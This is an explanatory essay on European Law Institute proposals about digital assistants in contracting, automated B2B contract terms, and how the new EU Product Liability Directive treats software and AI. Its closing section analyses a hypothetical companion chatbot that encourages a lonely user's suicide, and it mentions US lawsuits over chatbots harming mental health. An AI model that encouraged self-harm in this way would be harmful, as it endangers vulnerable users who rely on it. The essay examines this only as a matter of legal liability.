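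The Brussels think tank CERRE is less confident about the law. According to its paper *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, existing rules barely address how consumers, suppliers and traders should share the risk when an AI agent buys the wrong product. CERRE also finds that EU law protects consumers from manipulative design but does not give their agents equivalent protection. The sixth principle was meant to fill that gap. CERRE's view of liability is the more realistic one, because a claim against an app's supplier is of limited use to a consumer who must still pay the trader.

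### The 2025 rules and the second printer

ELI's Fellows adopted the finished rules on 15 April 2025. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), they have 25 articles in five chapters, which cover general principles, the design of assistants, their supply, the contracts they help to make, and suppliers' liability to third parties. Some obligations depend on the size of the business.

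The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises a launch event at which the Reporter Marie Jull Sørensen explained the main duties. Under Article 6, the supplier must have the consumer confirm each contract, give her a chance to object, or allow her to opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about problematic traders they become aware of. Under Article 22, the assistant's actions do not fully count as the consumer's if they depart from what one could reasonably expect, for instance because of a malfunction.

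Suppose a consumer tells her digital assistant to buy a printer for under €200, and it prepares an order for two from an online shop at €150 each. If the assistant asks for confirmation, she sees the error and refuses. If it only gives her a chance to object, she may miss the alert, and the order goes through.

The assistant's acts normally bind her, so the shop would expect €300. But she asked for one printer and had no reason to expect two, so under Article 22 she has a strong argument that the second purchase does not bind her. Her case would be weaker if the shop sold the printers as a pair for €190, because the assistant would have stayed within her budget and might have found the best offer. Under the interim report's approach, she would have had to pay for both printers because she failed to stop the order, and then claim against the supplier.

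She may not need Article 22 for printers, because EU law generally lets consumers withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, and she could send the second printer back. The article matters more where that right does not apply, as with a hotel room booked for a fixed date.

The shop received what looked like an ordinary order for two printers and could not see her instructions. At the same event, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, asked whether the rules are fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also thought that some liability provisions might discourage innovation by burdening suppliers too heavily. ELI treats an assistant as a tool, but she found agent-like features in the rules and doubted that ELI had avoided the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. She still praised the attempt to clarify responsibilities and thought it could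 help bring different legal traditions together.

Dirk Staudenmayer, a head of unit in the European Commission's justice department, welcomed the legal certainty the rules would bring but warned that some obligations might be too rigid and hold back innovation. The Commission, UNCITRAL and the consumer organisation BEUC had been observers on the project, according to the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. In *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, Twigg-Flesner (2025), who himself led the drafting, recommends the rules as a template for the United Kingdom.

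Tang's point about traders is the most serious of these objections. The supplier designs the assistant and is better placed than the shop to prevent a duplicate order, so the supplier should bear the cost. Whether Article 22 is fair to the shop therefore depends largely on how easily the shop can recover its loss from the supplier.

### Contract terms for businesses

Legislatures may take years to adopt model rules, if they ever do, but companies can write terms into their contracts immediately. ELI therefore began a project with UNCITRAL in December 2025 to draft model contract terms, starting with contracts between businesses and leaving consumer contracts for later. The terms could be included in a framework agreement between two companies that trade regularly, or in the conditions of an online marketplace.

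They build on UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 7 of the Model Law attributes an automated system's action according to the procedure the parties have agreed. If they have agreed none, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system. Under the same article, an unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to deny attribution.

The Council discussed the terms in March 2026, according to the European Law Institute's draft minutes. Wendehorst called the document excellent but noted that some options read like legislation and wondered whether companies would prefer concrete templates. She also suggested limits on how far an automated agent could commit a party. Another member, Michel Cannarsa, raised the possibility of a cooling-off period, such as a week in which a party could confirm its decision. There was some hesitation about the right level of detail.

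The seventh version of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), dated 28 May 2026, is marked as a working draft that ELI's governing bodies had not approved. Under its four terms, the parties must configure their systems as the contract requires, use only systems the contract permits, refrain from challenging a deal merely because no human supervised it, and accept the legal effects of what their own systems do.

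The drafters call the definition of an "unexpected outcome" one of the most challenging aspects of automated contracting, and they offer three versions. Suppose the buyer of the two printers is a company whose framework agreement with the seller allows automated orders for office equipment up to €1,000. Under the first version, an outcome is unexpected if the action fell outside the limits in the contract. The €300 order was within them, so the company must pay. The second version depends on what the parties could reasonably expect, which is open to dispute. The third compares the action with the user's own settings, and because the company had asked for one printer, the order counts as unexpected.

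The consequences depend on a further choice among four options. Under one, an unexpected order does not bind the company. Two others require the company to notify the seller promptly, and one of these states that the company remains bound if it does not. The fourth only lets the company object and ask the seller to release it, which gives it little protection against a seller who wants the sale.

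Three of the four options thus let a company escape a deal because the outcome was unexpected, but under the Model Law that is not a sufficient reason on its own. The Model Law probably resolves this conflict by giving priority to whatever procedure the parties have agreed. Companies that want certainty would do best to choose the first definition, because both sides can check an order against the contract, whereas the seller may be unable to check the buyer's settings.

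The May draft still consists largely of alternatives. It includes neither a cooling-off period nor a standard limit on what a system may spend, though companies can set such a limit themselves. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* gives March 2027 as the end of the project, four months later than an earlier version of the page, titled *ELI UNCITRAL Model Contractual Terms on Digital Assistants*.

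The European Commission is also preparing model terms for AI contracting, with guidance on choosing a system. ELI is due to speak at a webinar about the terms on 9 December 2026, according to the Commission's *Innovative technologies and data contracts*.

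## Who pays when software or AI causes harm

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 (the 1985 PLD), a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the producer without proving that the producer was careless, a rule known as strict liability. The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect. These rules fit software badly. They cover movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagree about whether a program sold on its own counts. They focus on when the producer put the product into circulation, although an update can introduce a defect years later. They do not compensate for lost data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) adds that victims struggled to prove defects in complex products, including those that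 use AI, and could not claim for property damage below €500.

### ELI's proposals, 2021 to 2023

ELI chose this problem for its first Innovation Paper, according to its *ELI Webinar on Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive* (2021). Twigg-Flesner wrote the paper, *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age*, published in January 2021. He wanted "product" to include goods with digital elements, and also digital content and some digital services supplied on their own. Under his proposals, courts would consider features such as regular updates when assessing a defect, damage would include damage to data, and the list of liable parties would reflect how firms now supply digital products.

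His main concern about proof was systems that combine devices and software from several firms. If the parts form a "commercial and technological unit", for example because the firms market them together, the victim should only have to show that the unit as a whole was defective. A producer who blamed faulty data from outside would have to prove that claim.

The Commission asked for views on product liability and AI in autumn 2021. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022), in *ELI Response to the Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, repeated most of these positions and made them more specific. AI would count as a product, as would software supplied by subscription, but raw data such as GPS maps would not. Liability would extend to firms that refurbish goods or supply updates, and perhaps to some online marketplaces. A producer could no longer escape liability by showing that the product was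 safe at launch if a later update had made it defective. Damage would include lost data but not pure economic loss (financial loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to property).

The group was wary of reversing the burden of proof. Facts that are hard for a victim to prove are often just as hard for a producer to disprove, so a reversal can decide the case. The group preferred to make producers hand over log files, and to let courts presume that missing logs would have helped the victim.

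Wendehorst had meanwhile drafted a complete directive, which the group developed into the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive*. The ELI Council approved it on 5 July 2022. The draft would cover all digital content and digital services, as defined in an existing EU directive on consumer contracts. A phone's operating system would be part of the phone, while a banking app that the owner installs would be a separate product.

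Under the draft, a product would be defective if it was less safe than its design required, even if the design was unusually cautious. A system would also be defective if it could learn dangerous behaviour after its sale. The draft listed four kinds of harm: death or injury, including psychological injury; damage to property, including business property; damage to files; and leaks of data. Importers and manufacturers' representatives would be liable alongside producers outside the EU. If there was no importer or representative, a marketplace would be liable where consumers could reasonably think it was the seller. Victims would have to prove their case, but national law could not make this too difficult. The burden of proof would shift to the producer if the product lacked legally required logs or broke a relevant safety rule.

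The Commission published its own proposal on 28 September 2022. ELI responded in *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023), which appeared as a Council draft on 9 December 2022 and in final form in January 2023. ELI welcomed the inclusion of software and the general test for a defect, but asked the Commission to state that the directive covered subscription software and that any departure from a product's design was a defect.

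ELI also objected to gaps in the harms the bill covered. The bill left out data leaks and let only individuals claim, which would exclude a family that owned its home through a company. An owner whose car was wrecked by defective tyres could claim for the car if she had bought the tyres separately, but not if the car came with them. ELI wanted the rules to name refurbishers and to make online platforms liable before fulfilment companies, which only store and send goods. It supported the bill's presumptions in favour of victims but found one of them contradictory. A victim had to show that a defect was "likely", which suggests a probability of 51%, but on "sufficiently relevant evidence", which in most countries suggests more.

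### What the EU adopted

The new Product Liability Directive (PLD), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for Member States to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains how the new rules treat software. It supplements the 2022 draft by the same scholars.

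| Question | ELI's 2022 draft | New PLD |
|---|---|---|
| What is a product? | Physical goods, digital content and digital services | Physical goods, software and files for manufacturing objects; a digital service only if a product needs it to work |
| When is it defective? | It is less safe than its design requires or people may expect | It is less safe than people may expect or the law requires |
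| Which harms count? | Injury, property damage, damaged files, leaked data | Injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, destroyed or corrupted private data |
| Who can claim? | People and companies | People only |
| Who pays? | Producer, importer, representative, some marketplaces; distributors as a last resort | Much the same, with fulfilment companies ahead of platforms |
| Who proves what? | The victim, with help from national law; the burden shifts in two cases | The victim, with court-ordered disclosure and several presumptions |

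ELI had borrowed "digital content" and "digital services" from consumer law so that courts could use the same definitions in both fields. EU legislators deliberately avoided those terms and chose "software", which they left undefined. They excluded mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and services as such. Courts must therefore distinguish software supplied over the internet, which is a product, from a service that a firm provides using software, which is not. ELI's wording would probably have covered a chatbot or a social media platform whether it counted as software or as a service.

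The new PLD goes further than ELI's consultation response in one respect. It treats a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product, so the system's manufacturer may be liable for errors in the data. Koch and colleagues wanted to leave out data of this kind.

Some changes between the bill and the final directive match ELI's requests. The final text mentions raw materials and software as a service, deals with damage in a separate article, and makes clear that victims can recover for pain and suffering where national law allows it. It no longer contains the phrase "sufficiently relevant evidence". ELI was less successful on the larger points. The directive still does not cover data leaks, companies' losses or property used only for business, and it keeps the rule about the tyres.

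The European Law Institute (ELI) says that its work "visibly inspired and informed" both the bill and the final directive, and that it had shared much of that work informally with EU institutions. This makes some influence plausible. But others also took part in the public consultations, and ELI took several of its ideas from a 2019 report by a Commission expert group, so the similarities do not establish that the EU institutions got these ideas from ELI.

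### Fault, strict liability and AI

Even an updated product liability law would leave some harm from AI uncovered. In a separate part of their response, Koch and colleagues considered three ways to deal with it.

The first was strict liability for whoever controls and benefits from a dangerous technology, as some countries impose on the keeper of a car. They would reserve this for inherently dangerous AI, and they doubted that a "high-risk" label under the AI Act was enough to justify it. For example, software that ranks job applicants can do serious harm, but hardly the kind that justifies treating it like a car.

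They were more sympathetic to presuming that a firm had been careless unless it proved otherwise. Many European countries treat the keepers of animals this way, because an animal may act unpredictably despite its training and outsiders cannot easily show what the keeper did wrong. They thought the presumption should apply only where proving carelessness would be disproportionately difficult or expensive.

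The third idea was to extend employers' liability for their staff to the software they use. A firm that would have to pay for a human assistant's mistake should also have to pay if it used software instead. Courts would judge the software by human standards until machines became better at preventing harm, and after that by the performance of comparable machines.

Koch and colleagues rejected a single liability regime for all AI. They asked why someone hit by a self-driving car should find it easier to win compensation than someone hit by an ordinary one. To decide who should bear the burden of proof when causation was uncertain, they would consider how likely it was that the technology had contributed, how well anyone could reconstruct what it did, and how serious the harm was.

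The Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, alongside its product liability bill. National law would still have defined fault, but common rules would have helped victims obtain evidence and eased their burden of proof. The European Law Institute (ELI) lists no separate response to this proposal in its catalogue of instruments, but in its comments on the product liability bill it objected to a complex set of rules for AI alone, which would leave victims of equally opaque technologies without the same help.

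ELI preferred a chapter of its own 2022 draft that applied to every technology. Under it, a firm that broke product safety law would have to pay for the resulting harm if the rule was meant to prevent that type of harm and the breach had increased the risk. The victim would not have to prove carelessness, but the firm could avoid liability by showing that something beyond its control had prevented it from complying. For example, a shop that kept selling an e-scooter after a recall for faulty speed control would be liable to a buyer who crashed because of that fault, but not to one whose battery caught fire.

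ELI called this chapter the "missing link" between the AI Act and compensation. Its example was credit-scoring software that wrongly rejects many reliable borrowers, while 30% of the bank employees meant to catch its errors do not understand its limitations. If the software's producer discovered this and did nothing, a rejected borrower could claim for her financial loss, provided she could prove causation. Strict product liability would not help her, because her loss is purely economic.

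The EU adopted neither solution. The Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in February 2025 and formally withdrew it that October. Fault-based claims over AI still depend on national law.

The new PLD is arguably enough. It treats AI as software, lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and allows judges to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer generally cannot escape liability by arguing that its system learned the dangerous behaviour after release. The abandoned directive would have helped claimants with evidence, but it would not have given them a new right to compensation without fault.

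In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, the Italian private-law specialist Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator liable to the victim, partly to prevent national laws from diverging. This conflicts with Koch and colleagues' doubts about using the AI Act's risk categories to decide liability.

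Bertolini is right that a gap remains, but its size depends on the harm. Someone injured by defective medical software now has a fairly strong claim against its developer. If a hospital misuses software that works properly, the patient must rely on national negligence or contract law. The rejected borrower has no claim under the new PLD, and strict liability would help her only if it also covered financial loss. ELI's chapter suited her case better, and legislators could still revive it without creating a special regime for AI.

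### A companion chatbot that harms its user

In the United States, thousands of lawsuits accuse social media and chatbot companies of harming users' mental health. A Los Angeles jury recently found Meta and YouTube liable for how they designed their platforms and for failing to warn users. The parents of a boy who died by suicide are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. ELI expects similar cases in Europe, and its 2026 supplement examines whether the new PLD could cover them.

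In one of its examples, a person uses a companion chatbot to combat loneliness and get advice. The chatbot encourages suicide, and the user survives an attempt with severe injuries. Liability could arise in three ways.

**The chatbot is itself a product.** This depends on whether the provider supplies software for the consumer to use, or uses software to serve the consumer. ELI compares the difference to that between buying a car and taking a taxi, and suggests four criteria:

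1. Who chooses this software over the alternatives?
2. Who decides when and how often to use it?
3. Who enters the prompts or other data?
4. Who is the main person checking the output?

Here the user chose the chatbot, decided when to open it, typed the messages and was the first to judge the replies. ELI therefore considers the chatbot clearly a product. If an app started conversations itself, it would be less clear who decides when to use it, but the other criteria would still point to the user.

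**The provider made software for its own use.** If a court decided that the chatbot was a service, the provider might still be liable as the manufacturer of the software behind it. ELI relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 case in which the EU's Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that a hospital service had made for its own use. This argument would probably fail against a provider that only licensed another company's model, though the model's developer could be liable. The argument matters more for social media, where a platform chooses and runs the software that selects posts. ELI warns that the Court might refuse to treat such software as separate from the service.

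An app on the user's phone is a product. If the app needs the chat service to perform one of its functions, the service may count as a component, and a dangerous service could make the app defective. ELI concedes that this reading may be far-fetched.

The Court has not yet ruled on any of these routes, and ELI's criteria are a proposal. But the first route is convincing for a companion chatbot, and a claimant would probably need the others only if that one failed.

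The provider might also argue that the chatbot only gave information, since the Court held in 2021 that a newspaper was not subject to product liability for harmful advice. ELI answers with the example of a horseradish poultice that should stay on the skin for eight minutes. A platform that merely displays a user's post giving the time as eight hours is not liable under these rules. It may be liable if its AI writes the faulty recipe, or if poor training makes its algorithm select the one wrong version over many correct ones. The companion chatbot generated its own replies, so the newspaper exception should not protect its provider.

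The user must next prove a defect. National courts will decide whether people are entitled to expect that a chatbot will not encourage suicide, and it is hard to see why they would not be. A warning in the terms of use would not make an otherwise defective chatbot safe, and a product intended for children must meet their particular needs. A court could also presume a defect from an "obvious malfunction", but only where it is clear what the product should never do. A chatbot that slowly deepens a user's isolation would be much harder to prove defective.

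The type of harm matters too. The injuries from the attempt clearly count. If the user had instead become anxious and withdrawn over months of conversation, the new PLD would require medically recognised and certified damage to psychological health that affects general health and could require treatment. Distress below that threshold does not count, even where national law would compensate it. ELI's 2022 draft also covered psychological damage likely to develop into a recognised illness.

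A diagnosis does not show what caused the illness. People may turn to a companion chatbot because they are already lonely or depressed, and the provider can argue that those earlier problems, or events such as bullying, caused the illness. The claimant can ask the court to presume causation if the harm is typical of the defect, or if proof is excessively difficult and a causal link is likely. The provider can try to rebut the presumption.

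The defendant can also argue that the user's own decision caused the physical injuries. In a 2020 study, Wendehorst and Yannic Duller proposed treating people's foreseeable reactions to software as part of how the software operates, which would weaken this defence. The new Product Liability Directive contains no such rule. National law determines how far a person's own act, or another contributing cause, affects liability, so the same claim could succeed in one Member State and fail in another.
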